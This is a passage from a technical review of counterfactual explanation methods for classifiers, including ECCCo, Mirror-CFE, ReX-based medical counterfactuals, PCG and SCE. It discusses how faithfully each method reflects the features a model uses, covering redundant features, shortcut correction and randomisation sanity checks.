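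Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets. The table shows results for one of them, California Housing, a dataset of house prices. The classifiers are an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate inputs as well as classify them. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Implausibility, joint energy |
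|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by about 9% compared with the basic search, but its counterfactuals were much less plausible. For the joint energy models, it improved on the basic search in both faithfulness and plausibility. REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo on these models, so using an outside generator does not necessarily reduce faithfulness by this measure if the generator has learned much the same distribution as f.

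Nearly all of the improvement in faithfulness comes from the energy term. Removing the conformal term raised unfaithfulness for the ordinary networks from 3.69 to 3.70, while removing the energy term raised it to 4.03. The gains on handwritten digits were tiny. For a simple network, ECCCo scored 0.243, compared with 0.247 for the basic search and 0.248 for REVISE.

### Scoring a method on what it optimises

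A reviewer objected that the faithfulness results are biased because ECCCo's search already optimises faithfulness. In a draft reply in the project's repository, Pat Alt concedes the point ("This is true") but argues that the bias is intentional. ECCCo favours faithfulness just as Wachter and colleagues' search favours small changes.

This reply justifies the design but doesn't justify using the scores as evidence. Finding close counterfactuals with a search that minimises distance shows that the search works, but not that close counterfactuals are better explanations.

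However, the test is not entirely circular, because ECCCo lowers the energy, while the score measures distance from samples. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried penalising the score directly. On a simple synthetic dataset, this reduced unfaithfulness to 0.06, compared with 0.19 for ECCCo, but they dropped the variant because it was slow and its results were less plausible. On another synthetic dataset, Circles, ECCCo with a joint energy model scored 0.69, hardly better than the basic search at 0.70, while REVISE scored 0.32. Only about half of each method's counterfactuals were valid on Circles.

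More seriously, the score can fail to reflect unnecessary changes. Suppose f's logits depend only on brightness in the two-feature example. Samples for the minus class then have minus brightness, but half have a plus shape and half a minus shape. A counterfactual that changes only brightness differs in shape from half the samples, and so does one that changes both features. Both get the same score, although changing the shape doesn't affect f's logits.

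### Faithful to the distribution, not always to the decision

ECCCo partly restores the guarantee that plausibility requirements remove. Every term in its objective except the distance depends on the input only through f's logits. If no logit depended on a changed feature, restoring that feature to its original value would shorten the distance without changing the other terms. In an exact solution, at least one logit must therefore depend on each changed feature. ECCCo+ loses this guarantee because it moves correlated features together.

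But a logit can depend on a feature that doesn't affect the decision. If a feature adds the same amount to every logit, it changes the energy but not the class probabilities. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every input can therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals.

Suppose shape s and brightness b are 1 for plus and −1 for minus, and the logits are

$$\text{logit}_{+}=3sb+s,\qquad \text{logit}_{-}=3sb-s$$

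The class probabilities depend only on the difference, 2s, so f's decision uses only shape. Changing only the shape of a plus image gives the minus class a probability of 88%, and so does changing both features. But the energy is 2 when only the shape changes and −4 when both features change, so $p_\theta$ is about 400 times higher with both changes. ECCCo will therefore change both unless the distance term has a large weight.

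One would expect this of a joint energy model, because its training lowers the energy of real inputs and raises that of generated ones. Trained on the two-feature data, it should learn that mixed images do not occur, even if its decisions depend only on shape. The more plausible counterfactuals in the table may therefore include changes that matter to the learned distribution but not to the decision. Altmeyer and colleagues' definition counts such changes as faithful, but they would mislead a doctor who wants to know which features led to a diagnosis.

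### Reflecting an image across the decision boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, present Mirror-CFE, which works with the features in f's last layer. f turns an image into a list of numbers z and computes each class score as a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The boundary between the source class s and the target class t is therefore flat in this feature space. With $W_m=W_t-W_s$ for the difference between the two classes' weights and $b_m$ for the difference between their constants, Mirror-CFE moves the original features $z_s$ straight towards and through the boundary:

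$$z_k=z_s-2k\,\frac{W_m^\top z_s+b_m}{\lVert W_m\rVert^2}\,W_m$$

The point reaches the boundary at k = 0.5. At k = 1 it is the mirror image of the original, with the two class probabilities swapped. Every point beyond the boundary is a candidate counterfactual, and a series of points can be shown as an animation of the change.

A second network, G, turns these points into images. G is trained so that f gives each image the probabilities that $z_k$ implies, and so that f's features for the image match $z_k$. Penalizing pixel distance from the original made G produce adversarial examples, so Chowdhury and colleagues instead keep ratios between distances similar in pixel space and feature space. The last layer loses fine detail, so G also receives features from f's earlier layers and edits them in regions that f's activations mark as relevant.

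The table compares Mirror-CFE with C3LT, the baseline whose images Chowdhury and colleagues found most sensible. C3LT learns how to move images between classes in a generator's code space. Blurring is meant to destroy adversarial noise. The last column shows the average change per pixel.

| Dataset | Method | Target label | Target label after blurring | Pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | C3LT | 100% | 79% | 0.17 |
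| Digits | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 100% | 99% | 0.16 |
| Digits | Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 100% | 99% | 0.26 |
| Clothing | C3LT | 100% | 87% | 0.32 |
| Clothing | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 99% | 99% | 0.12 |
| Clothing | Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 99% | 96% | 0.25 |
| Blood cells | C3LT | 99% | 99% | 0.16 |
| Blood cells | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 99% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Blood cells | Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 99% | 98% | 0.14 |
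| Faces | C3LT | 100% | 81% | 0.21 |
| Faces | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 94% | 87% | 0.08 |
| Faces | Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 94% | 89% | 0.08 |

The other baselines were REVISE, the direct optimisation methods CEM and PGD, and ExpGAN, which tended to produce images of the target class that did not resemble the original.

Mirror-CFE's results mostly keep the target label after blurring, but this does not prove that the changes mean anything to people. On both datasets, 99% of the first flips keep the target label when blurred, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe the first flips in their examples as adversarial for the blood cells and for two of the three pairs of clothing classes.

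Chowdhury and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely f's response to the finished image matches the intended response. G's images came very close on the first three datasets, where f's probabilities differed from the intended ones by 0.014 to 0.024 on average. But many different images can have the same features z, and the measure does not show which differences between the original and the finished image affect f's response.

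G can still introduce content from outside f because its training includes a discriminator that compares its output with real images. Suppose f's last layer records only brightness. G must still draw some shape, and training against the discriminator pushes it towards the shape that usually accompanies that brightness. The features from earlier layers help preserve the original shape, but G may redraw the object if it lies in a region marked as relevant.

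### Using evidence from real images without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, go further by training no additional model. They start with ReX, a tool that covers parts of an image, usually with black, and queries f on the result. From many such queries, ReX extracts a *sufficient explanation*, a small set of pixels that is enough by itself to produce f's answer. It can also find a *complete explanation*, a set of pixels that is sufficient and also changes f's answer when covered.

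Kelly and colleagues compute these explanations in advance for training images that f labels diseased. To explain a scan that f labels healthy, their method

1. finds the most similar of the diseased images and takes the pixel values from its explanation,
2. places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of that explanation or wherever a clinician chooses,
3. moves the pixels inside the rectangle step by step towards the nearest of those values, querying f after each step, and
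4. tries a larger rectangle if the label does not change.

Once the label flips, a smoothing step softens the outline. The procedure always gives the same result for the same input.

They tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which f had labelled negative. The baselines were GANterfactual (which uses a GAN), MoPaDi (a diffusion model), and naive pasting of the whole explanation. A result counted as a success only if it changed f's label and stayed within a given distance of the original.

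The version that used complete explanations did best at small distances. It succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48. On the skin images, naive pasting of complete explanations and both generators succeeded more often at larger distances, but they altered much more of the picture. The GAN changed most labels on the brain scans, but its results resembled one another far more than the original scans did.

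As with ECCCo, the test favours the method's design, because the method stops at the first flip and edits a small area. But a flip before smoothing shows that f responds to something in the edited region, as with QuAC's hybrids.

It is less certain what f responds to, because the method transfers pixel values without their arrangement. It can make a region as bright as a tumour but cannot copy the tumour's outline or texture. In the two-feature images, it could transfer brightness but not shape. None of the baselines fills the rectangle with arbitrary values, so the tests do not show whether values from an explanation work better than any other change of the same size.

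### Measuring distance with other networks

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on networks other than f. Its method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), uses the features of a network trained to resist adversarial attacks to measure how much an image has changed. A StyleGAN generator g produces the images.

PCG searches for a path of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, where $z_0$ represents the original image. It minimises

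$$\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_k$ is the output of layer k in the robust network, $w_k$ its weight and δt = 1/T. The path initially ends at a real image of the target class. PCG first smooths the path between the two images, then frees the endpoint and adds f's classification loss. From time to time, it replaces the endpoint with the point on the path that is closest to the original and that f already assigns to the target class.

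The most relevant baseline, RSGD-C, measures distance with f's own last-layer features. The table shows results for photographs of animals.

| Method | f's label flips | Robust perceptual distance | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

PCG changes f's label no more often than the other methods, but its images stay closer to the original on the robust measure. The semantic margin uses the features of another robust network to measure whether a counterfactual lies nearer to training images of the target class than to other training images. Zaher and colleagues list it under faithfulness, but it depends on the dataset's labels and not on f. If a collar makes f classify a cat as a dog, a counterfactual image of a cat with a collar would probably get a negative margin, even though it correctly shows f's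 mistake.

They also report a score that does involve f, which divides the gain in the target logit by the change in f's internal features. PCG scored 0.43 and RSGD-C 0.25. However, visible changes that leave f's internal features unchanged do not affect this score.

PCG therefore relies on an outside judgement about which changes are large. Zaher and colleagues write that their measure treats adversarial changes as large, but their formula appears to do the opposite. It measures a change by how strongly the robust network responds to it, and that network is trained to respond little to adversarial changes. PCG may instead avoid adversarial examples because it starts from a real image of the target class.

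That starting point contains every feature of the real image, including those that f ignores. The search tends to undo an unnecessary change if the robust network responds to it and the generator can produce the result. If the network barely responds, restoring the original feature does little to improve the search objective, so the change may remain.

### When a faithful counterfactual looks wrong

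In the 90% example, a faithful counterfactual of a minus image changes only its brightness. An expert who sees that the shape is still a minus might reject the explanation, but the fault lies in f, which misclassifies such objects.

Chowdhury and colleagues give a similar case from the clothing data, in which f misclassified a checked coat as a shirt. The counterfactual that f classified as a coat had no checks. Many shirts in the dataset are checked, so f may have learned to treat checks as evidence of a shirt, though coats can be checked too. But G was trained on the same clothing data, so it might have removed the checks even if this was not needed to change f's answer. Testing f on the same coat with only the checks removed would show whether removing them is enough to change its answer.

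Kelly and colleagues argue that counterfactuals used to audit a model need not be clinically plausible. If a small patch that no doctor would call a tumour makes f predict one, the auditor has found a fault that a plausible tumour in the same place would not have revealed.

Pat Alt likewise treats an implausible counterfactual as a sign that the model needs improvement. If people urgently need advice on how to get a different decision, Alt recommends REVISE and similar tools for now, and treats a large difference between their counterfactuals and ECCCo's as a warning about the model.

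This is sensible advice, but such a disagreement does not show that f makes mistakes on real inputs. On the housing data, the ordinary ensemble was 88% accurate and the joint energy ensemble 86%, even though ECCCo's counterfactuals were far less plausible for the ordinary ensemble. Training only for classification does not constrain the part that all logits share, so samples from an ordinary network can look strange even if its decisions are good.

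A better check is to look for real inputs that resemble the counterfactual. In the 90% example, such inputs exist, and f misclassifies all of them. If no such inputs exist, the counterfactual may still reveal a weakness that will matter when the data change, but it does not explain current errors.

### Does the feature space reveal redundancy?

Mirror-CFE follows a single line across the decision boundary, but moving along that line can change more than one of the features the classifier uses. Suppose the last layer contains shape s and brightness b, each equal to 1 for plus and 0 for minus. A classifier that requires both features could output plus when s + b exceeds 1.5, and one that requires only one of them could output plus when s + b exceeds 0.5. Starting from a plus image, Mirror-CFE lowers s and b equally for both of these classifiers, but lowers only s for a classifier that uses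 shape alone.

This path includes both features, whereas the smallest mask could miss one, but it does not show how f combines them. The both-needed classifier switches after each feature has fallen by 0.25 and the either-enough classifier after 0.75, but a viewer sees the two features fade together and cannot tell whether losing only one would change the class. In a real network, a single last-layer feature may also mix shape and brightness, so the viewer may not be able to separate them.

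ECCCo can also reveal a second feature that the classifier uses. The either-enough classifier needs only one changed feature to turn a minus image into a plus, but changing the other feature as well raises the plus score and lowers the energy. The energy term can therefore push the counterfactual beyond the first flip, as LeapFactual's injection can. Whether it adds the second feature depends on the weights in the objective. It may also add a feature that the decision does not use, as the earlier logit example showed.

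ReX's two kinds of explanation together give a clearer answer. Suppose f classifies a scan as diseased, the scan has a bright patch and a hospital's label in the corner, and covering either feature removes it cleanly.

| What f needs for "diseased" | Sufficient explanation | Complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | patch | patch |
| Hospital's label | hospital's label | hospital's label |
| Both | both | both |
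| Either | one of the two | both |

Each classifier has a different pair of explanations. But Kelly and colleagues' counterfactual method uses only one kind of explanation at a time. It merges the pixel values from that kind into a single list and then applies them in one place, so the final image shows only one way to cross the decision boundary.

Kelly and colleagues state that no image in their datasets has more than one sufficient explanation. If so, each sufficient explanation should also be complete, because otherwise the pixels outside it would be enough for f's answer and would contain a second sufficient explanation. Yet the method did better with complete explanations than with sufficient ones, so the two must have differed for at least some images. They may have differed because ReX only approximates both kinds, but ReX may also have missed some redundancy in f.

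## Using several counterfactuals and controlled edits to find every used feature

ReX can miss one of two features that are each enough for f's answer, and so can any method that returns a single counterfactual. A valid counterfactual shows that f uses at least one of the features that changed, but not whether f also uses features that stayed the same.

### How much a counterfactual narrows down the classifier

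Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation reveals about a function f as a whole. They start with a class of functions that f might belong to, such as all continuous functions. Seeing f's output for the input x₀ rules out every function that gives x₀ a different output. An explanation may rule out more, leaving only the functions for which the same explanation would be correct.

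They call an explanation *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one further function. It is *informative* if the remaining functions are also less complex as a group. Their measure of complexity is how well the group can fit random labels, known as the Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right]$$

Here the $x_i$ are n random inputs from the data distribution, each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the supremum is the best fit to these labels over all functions in the group $\mathcal F$.

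An ordinary counterfactual is not informative if f could be any continuous function, because the functions that agree with the counterfactual can fit random labels as well as the full set of continuous functions can. Suppose a continuous function is the best fit to n random inputs with random labels. Since a continuous function can pass through any finite number of points, another one has the same values at these inputs and also gives the counterfactual its target class.

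*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that a counterfactual is informative exactly when it has at least one of two kinds of stability. A counterfactual is stable if f gives the target class to every input in a box around it. It is stable around the input if there is a box around the original in which f gives every input the original class and the same change always leads to the target class. The proof covers continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1, and a data distribution with positive density throughout the input space.

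For a single random input and a decision threshold of 0.5, the best function without a guarantee outputs 1 if the random label is +1 and 0 if it is −1, so the complexity is 0.5. Now suppose the explanation guarantees the target class in a box that contains 10% of the data. In 5% of cases, the random input falls in the box and has the label −1. The output there can't go below 0.5, which lowers the complexity to 0.475. If the explanation guarantees the class of only the counterfactual itself, the random input has zero probability of landing on that exact point, so the complexity stays at 0.5.

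The explanation has to include the guarantee. If f is continuous and its output for the counterfactual is above the threshold, every point in some box around the counterfactual also has the target class, but the box may be tiny and the reader doesn't know its size.

### What the theorem leaves out

A counterfactual called "not informative" still rules out functions. If a hybrid differs from the original only in shape and f's output flips, f cannot be a function that ignores shape. The Rademacher complexity stays the same because f might respond to shape only in a tiny region around that one input. An auditor therefore learns that f sometimes uses shape, but not whether it generally does.

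The condition on the data matters more for redundant features. In the two-feature example, mixed images never occur, so the data distribution doesn't have positive density throughout the input space. The complexity measure draws its random inputs from the data, so it doesn't depend on f's outputs for mixed images. By this measure, finding out whether f uses shape or brightness would count as no information. Günther and colleagues give a similar example for Shapley values, in which all the data lie on a diagonal line. Changing a function away from the line can change its interventional Shapley values without affecting any prediction on the data.

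Training is also likely to produce only some of the possible continuous functions. Günther and colleagues prove that even an ordinary counterfactual is informative about a decision tree of limited depth, given enough random inputs. The same holds for functions whose output can't change faster than a known rate L, if the explanation includes f's output at the counterfactual. For example, if that output is 0.2 above the threshold and L is 10, every input within 0.02 of the counterfactual has the same class. But for an image network, L may be so large that this region is too small to be useful.

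A counterfactual that is provably the nearest one is informative even if the classifier could be any continuous function, because no closer input has a different class. Practical search methods don't prove that the counterfactual they find is the nearest.

Collecting more counterfactuals doesn't by itself remove the problem, because the argument about passing through finitely many points applies to any finite number of them. An auditor therefore needs either a guarantee about a region or a set of counterfactuals that tests particular features.

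### Stating where a counterfactual holds

The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose give the first of these. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, tells an applicant to increase their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this will work as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account. It also says that housing and other credits do not influence the prediction, but changes in other features, such as job, may.

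Günther and colleagues obtain these statements by reading the tests along the tree's path to the counterfactual. Together, the tests define a box in which the tree always gives the same answer. A feature that none of these tests uses can take any value within the box, though the tree may use it for other applicants.

Such a box would help with the two-feature example. Suppose a minus image has a counterfactual with plus shape and plus brightness. The box must exclude minus values of both features for the both-needed classifier, but it can include every brightness for the shape-only classifier. However, a box that requires plus shape and allows every brightness is also correct for the either-enough classifier, so a card with a single box could still omit the second feature. Boxes are also harder to obtain for image networks, because nobody can read them off the network's structure as one can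 with a small tree.

### Making the next counterfactual use another feature

Bender and colleagues' Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) looks for several counterfactuals and prevents each from repeating the changes in earlier ones. It combines three mechanisms with a diffusion model.

The first is smoothing, in which Bender and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to reproduce f's outputs on altered or blended images. The surrogate's gradients vary less from point to point than f's, so the search is less likely to get stuck at a small local optimum. SCE follows the surrogate's gradient but stops only when f's own prediction changes.

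The second keeps the edits sparse. SCE penalizes the total change and restores parts of the image to their original pixels after every step. ACE restores pixels only at the end, which may undo other desirable properties of the counterfactual.

The third is a lock that, once SCE has found a counterfactual, prevents later searches from changing the image in the same direction, either in the pixels or in the generator's internal code. In Bender and colleagues' illustration, f responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first counterfactual removes the bow tie, so the second has to keep it and removes the hat instead.

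SCE found two ways to change the output of a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of faces. One counterfactual darkened the hair, while another changed features associated with gender, for example by adding a beard. A user who saw only the first would have thought that the classifier was working as intended.

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME. In some datasets, they planted a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but is unrelated to the task. They added a copyright tag to photographs of smiling people, linked the brightness of a square to that of its background, and took healthy and cancerous tissue images from different hospitals.

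The table shows how often SCE changed f's answer and how different its two counterfactuals for the same image were. Diversity is 0 if both change the same underlying factors in the same proportions and 100 if the changes are unrelated. Gain is the share of f's errors that disappear after retraining using the counterfactuals, measured on test data without the shortcut.

| Task | SCE changes f's answer | Diversity, SCE | Diversity, best other method | Gain, SCE | Gain, best other method |
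|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 81% | 73 | 42 | – | – |
| Blond hair | 91% | 76 | 52 | – | – |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 94% | 31 | 2 | 70% | 38% |
| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 67% | 23 | 1 | 31% | 16% |
| Squares | 100% | 96 | 2 | 93% | 9% |
| Tissue | 53% | 34 | 19 | 22% | 16% |

SCE's lead in diversity partly comes from its design, since the other methods have no lock and only restart from different random noise. The gain is stronger evidence because no method optimises it directly. But SCE found no counterfactual for almost half of the tissue images, and a user who sees no counterfactual learns nothing about which features f uses.

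Bender and colleagues also removed each mechanism one at a time on the squares. Without smoothing, SCE changed f's answer for only 2% of the images. Without the lock, diversity fell from 96 to 7, but the gain fell only from 93% to 90%. Most of the repair therefore came from finding the background, which did not require a second counterfactual. Without the sparsity mechanism, diversity fell to 6.5 even with the lock in place, probably because the first counterfactual then changes several features at once and the lock leaves little for the second to change.

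### A surrogate may use a different feature

Smoothing adds a risk when features are redundant. If the surrogate learns only from images in which shape and brightness match, it can reproduce f's outputs perfectly even if f uses one feature and the surrogate uses the other. Blending a plus image with a minus image doesn't help, because both features change together in the blend. The alterations designed to fool the surrogate may change one feature without the other, but this isn't guaranteed.

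Suppose f uses shape and the surrogate uses brightness. The search first changes brightness, and f's prediction stays the same. SCE detects this because it queries f, but the surrogate's gradient still doesn't steer the search toward changing the shape. If the diffusion model then adds the shape that usually goes with the new brightness, f's prediction flips and the counterfactual contains an unnecessary change in brightness.

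One of Bender and colleagues' fidelity scores does not rule this out. It is the share of successful counterfactuals that also flip the prediction of a second surrogate, trained from different starting weights. SCE scored between 93% and 100% on five of the six tasks and 64% with the vision transformer. A high score suggests that the counterfactual does not exploit a quirk of one network's weights. But the second surrogate learns from f in the same way as the first and may also rely more on brightness. And if f responds to a faint texture that the second surrogate has not learned, a faithful counterfactual would count as a failure.

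Testing hybrids would catch the unnecessary change, if the edits can separate the features.

### Where blocking succeeds and fails

The next table shows what a search with a lock would find in the two-feature example if it could edit each feature separately and always made the smallest change that flips f. Where the search finds shape and brightness one after the other, it could find them in either order.

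| Classifier | Starting from a plus image | Starting from a minus image |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | shape, then nothing | shape, then nothing |
| Brightness only | brightness, then nothing | brightness, then nothing |
| Both needed | shape, then brightness | both at once, then nothing |
| Either enough | both at once, then nothing | shape, then brightness |

Blocking works best when each feature can change the answer by itself. For the either-enough classifier and a minus image, the first counterfactual changes the shape. The second must leave the shape at minus, so it changes the brightness, which also flips f's answer. This reveals that f uses brightness, which the smallest mask could miss.

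If both features must change to flip f's decision, they appear together in the first counterfactual. An ideal search would find them, but a gradient-based search may never move from the original image. For the smooth version of the either-enough classifier, s + b − sb, the slope is 1 − b with respect to shape and 1 − s with respect to brightness. Both slopes are zero for a plus image, where s = b = 1, so neither feature seems to matter. Smoothing may help, because each slope becomes positive when the other feature falls slightly.

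Blocking can also hide a feature that works only in combination with a blocked one. Suppose a classifier classifies a scan as diseased if it shows swelling together with either a bright patch or a hospital's label. For a healthy scan with none of these, the first counterfactual might add swelling and a patch. If the search then blocks both, it can only add the hospital's label, which has no effect without swelling. The search therefore ends without revealing that the classifier uses the label.

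The remedy is to block the parts of the first change one at a time. With only the patch blocked, the search can flip f's output by adding swelling and the hospital's label. With only the swelling blocked, it finds no counterfactual. Repeating this for every new counterfactual would eventually produce the full list of contrastive explanations, if every search finds a counterfactual whenever one exists. But the number of searches can grow quickly, and a diffusion model makes each one slow. SCE needs a pass through the generator and back for every step of every counterfactual, and Bender and colleagues typically generated only one or two per image.

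### Choosing the edit in advance

In SCE, the search determines which feature changes. In a controlled edit, a person chooses what to change and then checks how f responds.

Region-constrained counterfactuals (ICLR 2025) let the user choose a region of the image, and the search can change only what is inside it. If f's prediction flips, f responds to something in that region. Suppose the user outlines the bright patch on a diseased scan and the search finds no counterfactual. f may not use the patch, or the hospital's label in the corner may be enough to keep the prediction at "diseased". Repeating the search with the label covered would distinguish the two cases. Like a mask, a region can't separate an object's shape from its brightness.

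Choosing which feature to edit avoids that limitation if the generator can change the feature without altering the rest of the image. In 2024, researchers used FastDiME to add or remove a suspected shortcut and measured the effect on f. A method that can make such edits will not necessarily find shortcuts that nobody suspects. When Bender and colleagues used FastDiME as an ordinary counterfactual search on the squares, it changed f's prediction for only 24% of the images. Even then, it rarely changed the background, the shortcut f had learned.

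If removing the shortcut has no effect, the other feature may still carry the decision. The way to find out is to test all four combinations of the two features. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the *interaction* is

$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The quantity I measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. If the classifier outputs 1 only when both features are present, I = 1. If either feature is enough, I = −1. If the classifier uses only one of the features, I = 0, and changing each feature separately shows which one.

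The interaction depends on whether f's output is measured as a probability or as log odds. Suppose the log odds of "diseased" are −2 with neither feature, 2 with one and 6 with both. Each feature adds 4, so the interaction in log odds is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 12%, 88% and more than 99%, which give an interaction of about −0.64. Either feature alone is enough for a diagnosis of disease, so the probabilities better show whether one feature can hide the other.

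Ten suspected features form 45 pairs, few enough to test. Testing every combination of the ten would take 1,024 images per scan, so an auditor has to decide which larger combinations are worth testing.

Penzel and colleagues (2026) change one property gradually instead of adding or removing it. The researcher chooses the property, tries to keep the others fixed and tracks f's output at each step. This can reveal a loss of confidence too small to change the label. A flat curve is ambiguous, as the slopes for the smooth versions of the four classifiers show. The table gives the change in f's output per unit of shape at three fixed levels of brightness.

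| Classifier | Brightness 0 | Brightness 0.5 | Brightness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either enough | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At full brightness, the either-enough classifier gives the same flat curve as the brightness-only classifier. Lowering the brightness to 0.5 is enough to tell them apart. A researcher who suspects redundancy should therefore repeat the test with the other feature partly removed.

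Controlled edits can test only features that someone has thought of, while SCE can find unexpected ones, so it makes sense to use SCE to suggest features and controlled edits to confirm them. SCE is also useful after a null result, because running it with the suspected feature locked may reveal other features that support the decision.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways of correcting a classifier that relies on a shortcut. One of them, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), is the procedure that produced the gains in the SCE experiments.

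CFKD uses SCE to make counterfactuals of the training images and asks a teacher, ideally a human expert, to label each one. If f's prediction has changed but the teacher says the class has not, the counterfactual is "false", and CFKD adds it to the training data with the original image's label. It discards "true" counterfactuals, in which the class has also changed. In the 90% example, changing only the brightness of a minus image flips f's prediction, but the teacher still labels the image minus. Training on many such images trains f not to use brightness to determine the class.

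By contrast, Cao and colleagues labelled each of their standard galaxy counterfactuals with its target class even when that label was wrong, which may be why retraining on them lowered accuracy.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. Four of their five datasets had only 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version of each, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images, which left eight training images and two validation images for each of the two groups where it did not match, such as smiling people with a faint watermark. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut, because follicles at later growth stages tend to be larger.

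Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others, and CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently. The four other methods require labels for which images contain the shortcut. Labelling images by hand is often impractical, and an automated tool that groups them by their heatmaps worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. The small validation groups also made it hard to choose settings for any method, because accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

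These results support using counterfactuals to repair classifiers, with some reservations. Bender helped develop both SCE and CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of them. CFKD can be used without knowing which images contain the shortcut, but it needs a teacher who labels altered images correctly. In experiments, an unbiased model can serve as the teacher, but in practice anyone who had such a model could use it instead of f. Delzer and Bender also considered only one shortcut at a time, so their results don't show whether SCE finds every feature that f uses.

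Redundancy in f can also hide a shortcut from CFKD. Suppose shape defines the class, brightness is the shortcut, and f outputs plus if either feature is plus. A counterfactual that turns a plus image into a minus must then change both features. The teacher agrees that the new image is a minus, so CFKD treats the counterfactual as true and discards it. Starting from a minus image, SCE can change shape in one counterfactual and brightness in the other, and the teacher rejects the second because its shape is still minus.

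This also affects *feedback accuracy*, the share of true counterfactuals, which was proposed with CFKD as a sign of whether f has stopped using shortcuts. For this classifier it would be 100% on plus images and 50% on minus images, so it needs to be reported separately for each class.

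## Tests of whether an explanation tracks the model or the data

Feedback accuracy is used to evaluate the classifier, on the assumption that the counterfactuals describe it correctly. But a counterfactual can reflect f's decision boundary, the generator's learned model of real images or an artefact of the search, and Kelly and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to determine which.

A more informative test is to change which features f uses while keeping the data and the explainer the same. A faithful explanation should then change too, and one that stays the same does not depend on f. A change is weaker evidence that the explanation does depend on f, because explanations can also change for unrelated reasons. Diffusion methods, for example, start from random noise, so the test should first explain the same f twice to see how much the results vary by chance.

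### Randomising the classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests based on this principle for saliency methods, which produce heatmaps of the pixels that matter to a prediction. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, until none of the learned weights remained. They compared the new heatmap with the original at each stage. They also ran a version that randomised a single layer and left the others trained.

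The label test compares heatmaps for the same test images from two networks of the same design, one trained on the original labels and the other trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. The second network scored over 95% on its training images but no better than guessing on new ones. A method that passes is sensitive to the relation between images and labels that the first network learned.

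Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still recognisable and the ranking of pixels by absolute credit was still similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation between the signed heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

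Applied to counterfactuals, He and Gori's method would fail the weight test because it never queries f. A method that responds to f but also shows features f doesn't use would pass. One example is a generator that sorts its training images by f's predictions. If f has memorised shuffled labels, f sorts new images roughly at random, so the generator finds no difference between the groups and its counterfactuals look very different from those for the properly trained f. The method therefore passes the label test, even though it still changes the shape in most images when f uses only brightness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that both tests are necessary but not sufficient.

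### Noise passes, and some faithful explanations fail

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the weight test to rank methods. They compared it with an occlusion test, which blurs patches of an image and checks whether the patches given the most credit affect f the most. Guided backpropagation did badly on the weight test but clearly outperformed several gradient methods on the occlusion test.

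Part of the discrepancy comes from how researchers measure change. A common choice is structural similarity, which multiplies two factors for each pair of matching patches A and B in the two heatmaps. One factor compares the patches' average values, and the other is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c}$$

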